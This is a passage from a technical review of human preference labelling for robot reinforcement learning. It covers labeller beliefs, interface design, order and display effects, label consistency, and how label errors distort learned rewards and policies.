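The labellers agree about how bad a fall would be and differ only in how well they expect the car to drive. Labellers who choose the cliff road because they assume perfect steering may train a clumsy car to drive beside a cliff, while those who doubt the steering would send a capable car the long way round. Dandekar and colleagues argue that labellers should have in mind the best the robot could achieve after training on their answers. This may be better than its driving in the clips but worse than perfect. Labellers are unlikely to know that level, and often the engineers don't either.

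Researchers tested the argument in a simulation on a small grid with two cliff squares, using a program to supply the labels. They varied how often the robot made a random move and how often the program assumed it would. The correct assumption gave the best policy at three of the four noise levels. At the other level, where the robot moved at random 10% of the time, it scored 3.11 when the program assumed no random moves and 1.47 when it assumed the correct rate.

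Underestimating a faultless robot did more harm than assuming a flawed one was perfect. It lowered the faultless robot's average score from 7.92 to between 1.71 and 3.49, while assuming perfection in a robot that made random moves half the time lowered the score from −7.36 to −8.45. The results were also uneven, since assuming 10% random moves for the worst robot was more harmful than assuming none. They show that a mistaken belief can matter, but one small grid is weak evidence about which mistake is worse for real robots.

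The researchers then tested people's beliefs with videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched the car obey the traffic rules and overtake safely. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair faster and the other more cautious. The researchers removed many of the 259 participants through attention checks and a few more at random to make the groups equal, which left 46 people per group for the analysis.

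People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a pair with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crashes would be more cautious about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no introductory video. The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, so it doesn't show how beliefs affect choices people are less sure about.

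The crash video may also have made people cautious by reminding them how much they dislike accidents, whatever they thought of this car's skill. GPT-4 rated participants' written comments about the car as more negative after the crash video, so their opinion of it probably did fall. But the experiment can't separate the effect of that change in opinion from the effect of thinking more about safety. The researchers also didn't train a car on the two sets of answers.

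Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about known limits, such as a vehicle's wide turning circle, and showing them the latest policy from time to time during training. Both recommendations are sensible, but the study didn't test them. Showing recent runs also carries a risk, because labellers who see a robot crash often in the first week could keep rewarding unnecessary caution after it has become much better.

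Labellers may also answer differently if they know what their answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to have. Even telling labellers "your answers will help improve this robot" could therefore change the data.

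### Several questions in place of one

Wording can make a single overall question clearer, but the labeller still has to weigh everything at once. In *Freeform Preference Learning*, Torne and colleagues asked about each criterion separately, so the labeller didn't have to decide whether hygiene matters more than dropped toast. The reward model gives a run one total score per criterion, and the usual logistic formula applies to each criterion on its own.

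The researchers compared this method with a version that asked only which run was better overall. Each pair in that version had only one label, so they collected more pairs: 1,492 for the toast task, compared with 295 in the method with separate criteria. They also tested filtered behaviour cloning, which used no preference labels and imitated the original demonstrations and the robot's successful runs. Each success rate below comes from 20 runs on a physical robot arm.

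| Task | Separate criteria | One overall question | Imitating successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Put toast on a plate | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Fold shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Put a cube in the chosen bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

Torne and colleagues report a gain of 38 percentage points over methods that use success signals or a single preference. That is their method's lead over the next best one, imitation of successful runs. Its lead over asking the overall question was 41 points.

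The bowl task inflates this comparison. The operator chose one of three bowls at test time, and a single score for overall quality cannot represent that choice. Without this task, the averages are 73% for separate criteria and 39% for the overall question, still a large gap. Most of the gap comes from the toast task, where the robot succeeded in 14 of 20 runs with separate criteria and 2 of 20 with the overall question. The difference in folding shorts, 11 successes against 6, could easily be chance.

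These results don't show how much of the improvement came from the question. The policy changed along with it, because it received several scores as inputs in one version and a single score in the other. A simulated task in which the robot had to put two objects into the right containers in the right order gives some idea of the importance of each part:

| Labels | How the policy used the scores | Success |
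|---|---|---|
| Separate criteria | Received each score as an input | 84% |
| One overall question | Received the single score as an input | 79% |
| Separate criteria | Imitated runs more strongly if their average score was high | 18% |

Replacing the overall question with separate ones added five points, well within the margin of error for three training runs. Changing how the policy used the scores, with the same kind of labels and reward model, changed the result by 66 points. In this task, at least, the learning method mattered far more than the question.

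In another simulated task, the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but all the fast demonstrations used the left-hand peg. With separate scores for peg and speed, the policy learned to combine them and finished in about 253 steps, compared with about 392 with an overall score. The policy needed the separate answers to do this, and averaging them would have removed most of their benefit.

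A cleaner test would be to collect labels on separate criteria, average the scores into one, and train the same type of policy as in the overall-question version. Any remaining advantage would then come from the labels. Researchers could also repeat some queries to see whether people answer more consistently about hygiene than about overall quality. Torne and colleagues attribute the weak results of the overall question to ambiguous labels, which is plausible for the toast, but they infer this from the robot's performance and didn't measure whether people gave the same answer when asked again. Some of the paper's authors also collected the preferences, so the labels may reflect their knowledge of what the method was supposed to do.

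Asking several questions about the same videos made collecting each label about 1.85 times faster. With five criteria, a pair would still take around 2.7 times as long as with one overall question.

The trade-off between criteria also remains, but the operator makes it instead of the labeller, by choosing what scores to ask the policy for. If the robot can't be both fast and careful, the labels show which runs were faster and which were more careful, but not how much speed people would give up for care. This arrangement suits a task where customers want different things, but it is less suitable when the purpose of asking people was to learn the trade-off, such as how much delay is worth ten centimetres of space.

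The labellers also had less freedom than the name "freeform" suggests. Of the four physical tasks, they wrote their own criteria only for the toast, using 41 different labels that the researchers grouped into six topics. For the other three, the researchers fixed the list of criteria in advance.

Labellers also changed what they judged as the robot improved. In the first rounds of folding shorts, they mostly judged whether each fold had happened. Once the robot folded reliably, more of their answers concerned wrinkles and the alignment of the finished garment. The paper describes these labellers as writing their own criteria, but it also lists shorts among the tasks with fixed criteria, so they may only have changed which of those criteria they used.

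Either way, the shift is a problem for the single overall question. "Better" may mean "folded" in the first round and "folded without wrinkles" in the last, even though the wording on the screen is the same. The labeller's current standard is then a hidden context. If the engineers pool the overall labels from every round, they train the reward model on two kinds of judgement as if they were the same.

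## Order, fatigue, clip length and on-screen aids

A labeller's standards can also change within a single session. Someone comparing a hundred pairs of clips has often never watched the robot before. They work out what to look for during the first pairs, and they may be bored by the end.

### What happens during a session

In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) asked 12 people to compare 36 pairs of videos of a simulated robot arm moving a can from a table to a bin. The participants then watched recordings of their own screens, described what they had been thinking, and answered questions about what they found difficult.

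Eight participants struggled to form criteria that still worked when something new happened. One at first cared a lot about whether the robot knocked the can over, assuming it would then fail to grasp the can. When the robot later pushed a can down and picked it up anyway, the participant changed how much weight to give collisions, but any labels given under the old standard stayed in the data. Others could not tell whether a path was long because they didn't know how long the paths usually were.

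One participant overlooked a light collision between the can and the table, and several pointed out that a video doesn't show contact force.

Three participants felt bored and mentally exhausted, and one called the work "incredibly tedious". Many kept asking how many pairs were left. The interviews are good evidence that labelling is dull, but they don't show that the labels got worse, since a bored person may still answer carefully.

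### Highlighting features and ordering the pairs

Lyu and colleagues used the interviews to design FARPLS, a labelling system that adds several aids to the usual pair of videos. It calculates eleven features of each run from the simulator's records. The last column below shows how many of the 21 people who used a plain interface in their later experiment said they had not noticed each feature.

| Criterion | Feature | What the system calculates | Overlooked by |
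|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collision | Contacts between objects, except the gripper's fingers on the chosen can | 0 |
| Safety | Distance | How near the can comes to a table edge, and how high it rises | 2 |
| Safety | Contact force | Greatest force at the end of the arm | 14 |
| Efficiency | Speed | Average speed of the end of the arm | 7 |
| Efficiency | Path length | Distance travelled in each stage | 6 |
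| Efficiency | Time | Duration of each stage and of the whole run | 6 |
| Efficiency | Power usage | Total joint rotation, as a substitute for power | 18 |
| Task quality | Speed smoothness | Total acceleration | 7 |
| Task quality | Trajectory smoothness | Total change of direction | 2 |
| Task quality | Orientation | Greatest angle between can and gripper | 8 |
| Task quality | Grasp position | Greatest offset between can and gripper during the grasp | 7 |

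Buttons under the videos jump to important moments, such as a collision or the highest point of the lift. If both runs contain the moment, the system loops the two versions together. It also draws a chart of how one feature varies across the dataset and marks the two runs on it. For each run, it picks the feature with the largest value of

$$|z|=\left|\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right|$$

where $x$ is the run's value, $\mu$ is the average and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. These charts help a labeller who doesn't know what a normal path length is, and they can display force, which video can't. But $z$ measures how unusual a value is, not how much it matters. If nearly all the paths are the same length, a few extra centimetres could earn a chart while a much clumsier grasp does not.

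FARPLS also sets the order of the pairs. It groups similar runs into clusters and starts with pairs from clusters the labeller hasn't seen, so that the labeller quickly learns the range of behaviour. After that, it prioritises pairs with few labels, then ranks them by factors such as how different the two runs are and how much people have disagreed about them. This produces a mixture of easy and hard pairs.

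After the first 15 pairs, and then after every ten, the system repeats a randomly chosen earlier pair without marking it as a repeat. Labellers who give the same answer see a message of praise, while those who give a different answer see a message asking if they are tired and suggesting a break.

### What the aids changed

The researchers tested FARPLS on 42 new participants, half of whom used a plain interface with two videos and a progress bar. Everyone labelled 105 different pairs and ten repeats. All the pairs came from the same 30 successful robot runs.

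| | Plain interface | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s |
| Time per pair (from the totals) | 11.7 s | 16.3 s |
| Ease of establishing criteria (1–7) | 4.67 | 5.62 |
| Boredom (1–7) | 4.95 | 4.19 |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Confidence in the labels (1–7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |

The gain in repeat agreement is statistically significant (p = 0.005, one-sided), but its size is uncertain. With 21 people per group and ten repeats per person, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points. The evidence on boredom is weaker (p = 0.04, one-sided), especially since boredom was one of 13 ratings about difficulties with the task. Neither mental effort nor confidence differed significantly between the groups.

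The navigation study lacks a figure for repeat agreement under a single interface, and the 79% is a useful estimate of it. If that rate held there, changing the interface would have to reverse about 17% of preferences to produce the published results. The tasks are different enough that this is only a rough guide.

It is unclear which part of FARPLS made people more consistent, because the charts, buttons, order of the pairs and messages all changed together. The order may have helped only by making the repeated pairs easier, since the system began with very different runs and drew each check from pairs the person had already labelled. The messages may also have had an effect, because people who were asked if they were tired right after answering might have guessed that the system was testing them. Participants using FARPLS also spent longer on each pair, which alone might have made them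 more consistent.

A chart can make labels more reliable without making them more valid. A labeller who always chooses the run with less joint rotation will be consistent, even if they wouldn't care about power usage when standing beside the real robot.

The extra time matters as well. In the earlier model of misreported preferences, repeat agreement $r$ and the error rate $e$ are related by

$$2r-1=(1-2e)^2$$

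When a group is split fairly evenly between two runs, the number of labels needed to measure the split is roughly proportional to $1/(1-2e)^2$. Each label therefore provides about $2r-1$ times as much information as an error-free label, or 0.58 with the plain interface and 0.78 with FARPLS. FARPLS labels are 34% more informative but take 39% longer, so the two interfaces reduce random error about equally per hour of work. The better argument for FARPLS is that it shows people things they would otherwise miss. If people don't notice a hard impact, collecting more labels from them can't teach a robot to avoid it.

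The results provide little evidence about fatigue. The researchers averaged the ten repeats, so the figures don't show whether people became less consistent towards the end. Participants answered faster as the session went on, but practice and carelessness would both have that effect.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that labellers may be overconfident, because the less consistent group was about as confident as the other. This is only weak evidence, since an average confidence of 4.81 out of 7 is modest and nobody asked the participants how often they expected to repeat their answers. Still, the two groups' similar confidence suggests that asking people how sure they feel is a poor way to check their labels.

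The researchers did not train a reward model or a policy on any of these labels, citing the limited number of participants and labels. But the 42 people gave 4,410 answers to the unrepeated pairs, about six times as many as the 700 that Christiano and colleagues used to train simulated robots in 2017. The larger obstacle may be that all the answers concern the same 30 successful runs, so a reward model would have no examples of failure to learn from. It is still unknown whether a robot trained on the more consistent labels would behave better.

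### Showing each clip's total reward

A chart of contact force helps labellers judge a clip, but showing them the clip's total reward nearly tells them which clip to choose. In Cao and colleagues' human test, five volunteers gave 400 labels in batches of 20 while the robot trained, and the interface displayed each clip's total reward above its animation. The researchers intended the number only as "a soft reference", since people don't judge clips by total reward alone.

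The numbers shown to labellers in Cao and colleagues' study probably anchored some answers, as displayed scores did in the grid-world experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. The study had no group that labelled without the numbers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

How much this matters depends on where the number comes from. If it is the simulator's true reward, labellers who follow it are copying the formula their judgement was supposed to replace, and the test becomes more like one in which a program does the labelling. If it comes from the reward model being trained, the labellers may reinforce the model's mistakes. For example, if the model overvalues clips in which the gripper hovers near a window handle, a labeller who sees the higher number and chooses such a clip adds training data that favours hovering.

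Cao and colleagues' comparison of their method with an existing one may still be fair if both received labels through this interface. Their claim that the method copes with noisy human answers is less well supported, because people who follow a displayed total make fewer random errors. Researchers could measure the anchoring by showing false totals on a few pairs and counting how often the labellers' choices followed them.

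### A cute robot, and the robot seen first

The robot's appearance might also affect feedback. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) displayed one of two faces on a tablet attached to a robot. The cute face had large eyes in the middle of the screen, and the plain one had smaller eyes higher up. Fourteen people saw both faces and watched four recordings of each. The robot tried to pick up a soft toy and put it in the right place, and succeeded in two of the four. While watching, participants pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval.

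Participants rated the cute version 4.0 out of 5 for cuteness and the plain version 2.79. They also gave the cute version an average of 2.65 positive responses for every negative one, compared with 1.71 for the plain version, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.061, even with a one-sided test). The researchers acknowledge this in their results but claim a statistical effect in their conclusion. The averages are also sensitive to a few people. Someone who presses the approval key eight times and the disapproval key once has a ratio of 8, and a second disapproval would halve it. The robot's gripper also stopped working for part of the study, which further complicates the comparison.

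Even if cuteness does make people more generous, it may matter little for paired comparisons. Suppose a cute face adds the same bonus $c$ to a person's opinion of every clip. Both clips in a query normally show the same robot, so the bonus cancels:

$$(R_A+c)-(R_B+c)=R_A-R_B$$

Generosity doesn't cancel out when people respond to one clip at a time, as they did here. Eggers and colleagues cite earlier work by Knox and Stone in which 17% of participants kept rewarding a program that was playing Tetris terribly. To counter this, they tried a learning method that randomly turns some approvals into disapprovals. But the method uses the task's true reward to decide who is being too generous, and engineers usually ask for human feedback because they don't have that reward.

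The order of the robots may have mattered too. On average, participants gave the first robot they saw an overall rating of 3.86 out of 5 and the second 3.35. That difference could easily be chance in such a small study, and the researchers don't report a test of it. The cuteness ratings show how an order effect might arise:

| | Cute face | Plain face | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated first | 3.71 | 3.14 | 0.57 |
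| Rated second | 4.29 | 2.43 | 1.86 |

The gap is about three times as large among the second ratings. Eggers and colleagues suspect that people used the first robot as a baseline, so the cute face looked cuter and the plain face plainer when seen second. Only seven people saw the robots in each order, so the pattern could also be partly chance.

### What counterbalancing can fix

Researchers usually counterbalance order effects by showing A first to half the people and B first to the other half. This corrects the average but not the individual answers.

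Suppose clip A is slightly better than clip B, with a difference in return of $d=0.2$, and whichever clip comes first gets a bonus of $b=0.5$. The chance of preferring A is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d\pm b)}}$$

with a plus sign if A comes first and a minus sign if it comes second. Without any order effect, people would choose A 55% of the time. They choose it 67% of the time when it comes first and 43% when it comes second. The average of those two figures is again 55%, so a study that counterbalances the order gets the right overall share. But a person who sees A second will probably choose the worse clip, and knowing that other people saw the clips in the opposite order doesn't correct that person's label.

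This matters most for a robot that learns one person's preferences from a few dozen answers. In a large dataset with random order, the bonus helps some clips and hurts others, so it acts mostly as extra noise. With few answers, the errors may not balance. Repeating a query exposes the problem only if the clips are swapped, since otherwise the same clip gets the bonus both times.

The size of any such bonus for robot clips is unknown. The ratings by Eggers and colleagues concern whole robots, not clips in a query.

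### Clip length, speed and layout

Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that the reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. Cutting clips to less than one or two seconds saved labellers little time, because they still needed a moment to understand the scene. For longer clips, the time to answer grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers therefore aimed for the shortest clips for which this proportional relationship held.

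Longer clips are less informative per frame partly because the reward model's formula adds up the rewards in a clip, so a single label pushes the reward of every moment in the same direction. If a labeller rejects a clip from a 20-frame-per-second video because of a collision that lasts three frames, the collision makes up 10% of the clip when the clip is 1.5 seconds long, but about 2% when it is eight seconds long. In the longer clip, the reward model needs other comparisons to learn that the remaining 98% was harmless.

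Short clips, by contrast, can cut off the consequences of a movement. The participant interviewed for FARPLS who saw the robot knock a can down and then pick it up would have missed the recovery if the clip had ended at the fall. Short clips are suited to judging a particular movement rather than the outcome, for which whole runs are better.

Playing videos faster would save time, but it would also change what people judge. Suppose someone likes a robot to pass at 0.5 metres per second and compares runs at 0.3 and 0.5. At normal speed they choose the faster run. At double speed the runs appear to move at 0.6 and 1.0 metres per second, so a person who takes the video at face value chooses the slower one. Telling labellers that the video is sped up might help, but they would have to correct for it in their heads. Jerky motion would also look worse, and participants in the FARPLS interviews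 cared about smoothness.

Video layout involves a similar compromise. When two videos play side by side, a person can look directly at only one gripper at a time and may miss a brief contact in the other video. When the videos play one after the other, the person can follow each run but has to remember the first while watching the second. The navigation study by de Heuvel and colleagues showed runs one after the other without replay, so participants had to rely on memory. FARPLS let people play the videos together or separately, and its looping buttons eased both problems.

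None of these three studies compared playback speeds, or compared side-by-side with sequential display. The arguments about these display choices are reasonable, but they rest on how attention and memory work in general, not on measured changes in robot labels.

### How steady labels are in recent datasets

Repeat agreement of 79% is not directly comparable with the figures of 90% or more in some recent robot datasets, because those figures measure different things.

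*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring repeat agreement. The researchers showed ten people images of 1,800 everyday scenes and asked which of five written actions they would want a robot to take, allowing more than one choice. Each person answered 20 scenes twice, without being told which ones, and the researchers calculated the share of individual choices that stayed the same. They treat disagreement between people as a real difference in preference, and changes in one person's answers as noise.

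The baseline for this measure is about 51%, the share of choices that someone would repeat by ticking boxes at random at the participants' average rate of 2.24 actions out of five. When the researchers average scores across people, they weight each person's scores by the share of choices that person repeated, so a random ticker would count about half as much as a perfectly consistent participant. In practice the weights make little difference. For one of the models they tested, the overall score is 71.4, and a plain average of the ten people's scores is 71.0. Participants chose between sentences, so their answers don't show how consistently people judge robot motion.

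Judging whether a robot succeeded is easier. In *PROVE*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the group that built FARPLS) had people judge 6,500 simulated runs of household actions such as placing a mug or closing a lid. The simulator's built-in checks matched the human verdicts only 69% of the time. One check passed a mug that was lying on its side because it was near the coffee dispenser. PROVE, an automated judge that generates the conditions for success before it is given the outcome, matched the human verdicts on 96.8% of runs.

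The researchers also report that human reviewers sided with PROVE in 95.4% of the cases where it disagreed with the simulator. This doesn't measure agreement between labellers. The 96.8% figure is more informative about human consistency, because random mistakes in the human verdicts would have lowered it; an independent judge can't predict them. Unless PROVE shared the people's mistakes, no more than about 3% of the verdicts can be wrong. If several people settled each verdict together, one person working alone might make more mistakes.

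In *Eval-Actions*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked ten experts to score recordings of physical robots from 1 to 10 for overall quality. One expert's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the others' scores. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the runs, was 0.88 for a single expert and 0.99 for the average of all ten.

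These figures are impressive, but they don't show that experts agree about style. The experts knew whether each run had succeeded, and success was one of the scoring criteria. Suppose half the runs fail and score 2 on average, while the successful ones average 7. Within each group, suppose that true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and so does an expert's error. Among the successful runs, real differences then account for only half of the variation, an intraclass correlation of 0.5. Across all the runs, the gap between success and failure adds $2.5^2$ to the real variation, and the correlation becomes

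$$\frac{1+2.5^2}{1+2.5^2+1}=0.88$$

These invented numbers reproduce the published figure even though the experts in the example agree only moderately about how well the robot moved. Reporting the correlation for successful runs alone would show how much of the experts' agreement is about movement.

### Success and style need different benchmarks

Whether a robot should take the wide or the narrow route past a person depends partly on who is asked, unlike whether a mug is standing upright, which is a fact that a labeller can get wrong. Two careful people can disagree about the route, and either can change their mind when the choice is close.

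The mug and the route therefore need different pass marks for agreement. Requiring 95% is reasonable for the mug, but for the route it would reject careful labellers or leave only pairs with an obvious answer, from which the robot would learn little about what people want in close cases. An 80% pass mark might be realistic for the route, but it would accept someone who misjudges one mug in five.

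The remedies differ too. Asking five people about the mug and taking the majority view removes most mistakes, but doing the same for the route discards the preferences of everyone who disagreed with the majority.

Discarding inconsistent answers has a similar risk. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found systematic inconsistencies in ratings of text. If robot labels have similar inconsistencies, discarding every answer that changed on repetition would remove some kinds of run more than others, and the reward model would have the least data on the runs people were least sure about.

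## How label errors reach the reward and the policy

If an engineer keeps every answer, the training data will include wrong ones. Random errors are equally likely to go against either clip in a pair, while systematic errors favour one kind of behaviour, such as a straight path, whatever the labellers would want. With enough labels, a reward model can learn the majority's choice despite random errors, but a systematic error can reverse that choice however many people answer.

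### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose labellers who made no mistakes would choose clip A over clip B with probability $p$, and that a mistake flips each answer with probability $e$. An answer of A then means either that the labeller preferred A and made no mistake, or that they preferred B and slipped. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, who are not the group that measured preferred distances in a headset, add up the two cases. With a constant error rate, the share of answers for A becomes

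$$p'=(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)=e+(1-2e)\,p$$

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to the majority:

$$p'-\tfrac12=(1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

As long as the error rate $e$ is below 50%, label errors leave the majority on the same side but move it closer to an even split. At $e=0.19$, the rate that could explain all the disagreement between the headset and overhead video in the Bonn navigation study, a 55% preference appears as 53.1%. Showing that a share is two standard errors above 50% takes about 400 answers when the share is 55% and about 1,040 when it is 53.1%, an increase by a factor of $1/(1-2e)^2$, or 2.6.

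When some labels are wrong, collecting more of them can recover which option people prefer, but not how strongly they prefer it. Suppose error-free labellers would reject a collision 99% of the time and a slightly jerky movement 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those shares correspond to reward gaps of 4.6 and 0.2, so the collision is about 23 times as bad as the jerky movement. If 19% of answers flip, the shares fall to 80% and 53%. The reward gaps shrink to 1.41 and 0.124, which makes the collision appear only 11 times as bad. A robot trained on these labels would take about twice the risk of a collision for the same gain in smoothness.

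Including the error rate in the formula corrects this if the rate is accurate. Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random, which amounts to a flip rate of 5% because half of random answers are correct by chance. People also probably make fewer mistakes about collisions than about jerkiness, which would preserve more of the difference.

### Systematic errors move the best route

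Suppose people want a robot to swing one metre wide of a bystander, and that a swing of $w$ metres is worth $-4(w-1)^2$ to them. On a certain display, straight paths look better than they are, which lowers the apparent value of each swing by $2w$. The reward model learns

$$-4(w-1)^2-2w$$

This is highest at $w=0.75$, so the trained robot passes 25 centimetres closer than people want.

Without the display effect, 59% of labellers would choose a 1-metre swing over a 0.7-metre one. Random flips at a rate of 19% would lower that to 56%, still a majority for the right run, but the display effect lowers it to 44%. With 100 answers, the standard error is about five percentage points, so the engineer might suspect a tie, but with 10,000 it is half a point and the wrong run has a clear majority.

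Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, found a similar contrast when they trained a simulated walking robot on answers from five simulated labellers. With two reliable labellers and three who answered at random, the robot scored only 263 after 500 comparisons but did well after 3,000 to 5,000. Extra comparisons brought no such improvement when labellers who consistently gave the opposite answer dominated the group.

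Real display effects are unlikely to reverse every answer, and they may be too small to matter. The three policies from the navigation study can't show whether they matter.

### Equal error rates can do unequal damage

Li and colleagues tested whether it matters which labels are wrong. A program used the true reward to compare clips of three simulated robots, and the researchers then flipped 10% to 40% of its answers. They flipped answers at random in some tests and for particular kinds of pairs in others. They trained the robots with RIME, a 2024 method that looks for labels that contradict the reward model's predictions.

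When 10% of the labels were wrong, errors that followed a pattern led to a lower average score than random errors in 20 of 24 comparisons. Each average came from only five runs, and eight comparisons for each robot shared the same random-error result, so the count is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of the differences were very large. With 40% of the labels wrong, a simulated running robot scored 309 when the errors were random and 2 when they fell on the pairs that the reward model was least able to separate.

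Patterned errors can also do less harm than random ones. With 40% of labels wrong, a walking robot scored 360 when the errors fell on pairs with similar movements and 120 when they were random. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, a small vision-language model gave the wrong answer 46% of the time, close to guessing. The policy trained on its answers scored −201, while one trained with the same rate of random errors scored −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical pictures, and confusing two nearly equal positions does little harm to what the robot learns.

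This protection depends on the dataset also including pairs that differ a lot. Suppose each extra metre of clearance is worth 2 to people, and a display lowers the share who choose the wider run by ten percentage points:

| Pairs in the dataset | True share choosing the wider run | Share on the display | Learned value of a metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs 10 cm apart | 55% | 45% | −2.0 |
| Runs 1 m apart | 88% | 78% | 1.3 |
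| Equal numbers of both, with only the close pairs affected | 55% and 88% | 45% and 88% | 1.9 |

When trained only on close pairs, the robot learns a reward that penalizes giving people space. Adding pairs a metre apart almost eliminates this error, because they carry far more information about the value of clearance. Many pairs in the navigation study were probably close, so its reward models may have had little protection against the error.

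### How wrong can the reward become?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for a general limit on how wrong the inferred reward can be, given how wrong the assumed model of human behaviour is. They studied demonstrations, in which a person performs a task and a program infers the reward that best explains the person's actions. The program needs a formula for how people act, just as preference learning needs the Bradley-Terry model.

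Here $\pi^*$ is the set of probabilities with which the person chooses each action, and $\tilde\pi$ is the set the program assumes. The true reward has parameters $\theta^*$, and the program infers $\tilde\theta$. Hong and colleagues measured the difference between $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more.

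Their pessimistic theorem concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as setting a motor's power. For any set of demonstrations and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that limit in every situation and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared distance between $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$ is more than half the largest squared distance between any two settings of the parameters.

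The proof uses a hypothetical person whose behaviour is designed around the data. In one example, the dataset contains a single action, and the person is a billion times more likely than the model assumes to choose actions in a tiny interval around it, but only if the reward parameter is below 0.001. The interval can be so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes, yet the recorded action falls inside it and misleads the program. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

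They also proved a more reassuring result under two assumptions:

- If the program used the correct model of the person, exactly one setting of the reward parameters would fit the demonstrations best.
- The real and assumed probabilities are "strongly log-concave" in the reward parameters. For every action, the logarithm of its probability must curve downwards by at least a fixed amount $c>0$ as the parameters change. An action that has become less likely as a parameter rises can't become more likely again as it rises further.

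The expected error then satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb E_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

where the left side averages over possible datasets and the right side over the situations $s$ that the person encounters. The bound is linear in the squared error. Halving the divergence therefore halves the limit on the squared error, but lowers the limit on the error itself by only 29%. If $c$ is very small, the limit may be too loose to be useful.

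### Tests of the bound and what they imply for displays

Hong and colleagues tested how differences in behaviour affect the learned reward. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint or continue past lava to a more valuable goal. Some simulated people underestimated the 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction, while others cared too much about immediate reward. In a spacecraft-landing game, simulated pilots misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning. In all these tests, small differences in behaviour led to small errors in the reward.

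The researchers then recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The closer the assumed model came to this policy, the more accurately the program inferred the landing pad's location. The test is encouraging but simple, because the program had to infer only one number and the researchers had merged the ten players' different habits into one policy.

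By analogy, a display that changes people's answers slightly should usually change the learned reward slightly. However, preference learning on robots may not meet either of the assumptions behind this inference. More than one reward can fit the data equally well, because comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal a constant reward added to every step. A neural network's predictions also need not be log-concave in its parameters.

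In some environments, a small error in the reward can change the robot's behaviour a great deal, so Hong and colleagues limited their bound to the reward. For example, a robot might be able to pass a person on either side, with the route on the right scoring 5. It would go left if the left route scored 5.01 and right if it scored 4.99. That small difference could decide whether the robot passes the top of a staircase.

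### When the labeller could not assess every option

A choice is informative only if the person could have chosen something else. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheaper packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

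Freedman and colleagues simulated this mistake with demonstrations in four grid worlds containing lava. In each test, a simulated person chose the best route from one set, while the robot assumed the person had chosen from another. The table shows how much less reward the robot earned, on average, than a robot that knew the correct set. There were 24 tests of each kind.

| Was the best route available to the person? | Routes the robot assumed were available | Average loss |
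|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the person's routes | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of the person's routes and others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the person's routes and others | −0.001 |
| No | All of the person's routes and others | 0.23 |
| No | Some of the person's routes and others | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake, so the robot often behaved as well as it would have with the correct set. The high average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the largest of which was 24.7. In one example, the person had only two poor routes available and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot wrongly assumed that several shorter routes with less lava were also available, so it inferred that the person preferred long routes through lava.

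Wording caused a similar error in another test. The simulated person took "goal" to mean the place where a route must end, so they never considered a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. The robot treated that route as one they had rejected.

Even in comparisons, where the options are the two clips on the screen, the labeller may not have assessed both. Suppose that in 30% of queries people watch only the first clip properly and choose it. If 40% would choose clip A after watching both, 58% choose it when it comes first. Showing the clips in random order lowers this to 43%, the same as if 15% of labels were flipped at random, so most people again choose clip B, as they would after watching both. Random order doesn't help if a clip's content determines whether people assess it, for example if they stop watching long runs before the end.

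### Hidden context and the Borda count

Pooling labels from two interfaces also creates a problem, even if every labeller watches carefully and answers consistently. A hidden context is anything that affects the labels but isn't given to the reward model, such as the interface, the labeller's identity or the day of the week. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out how the usual method combines labels from different contexts.

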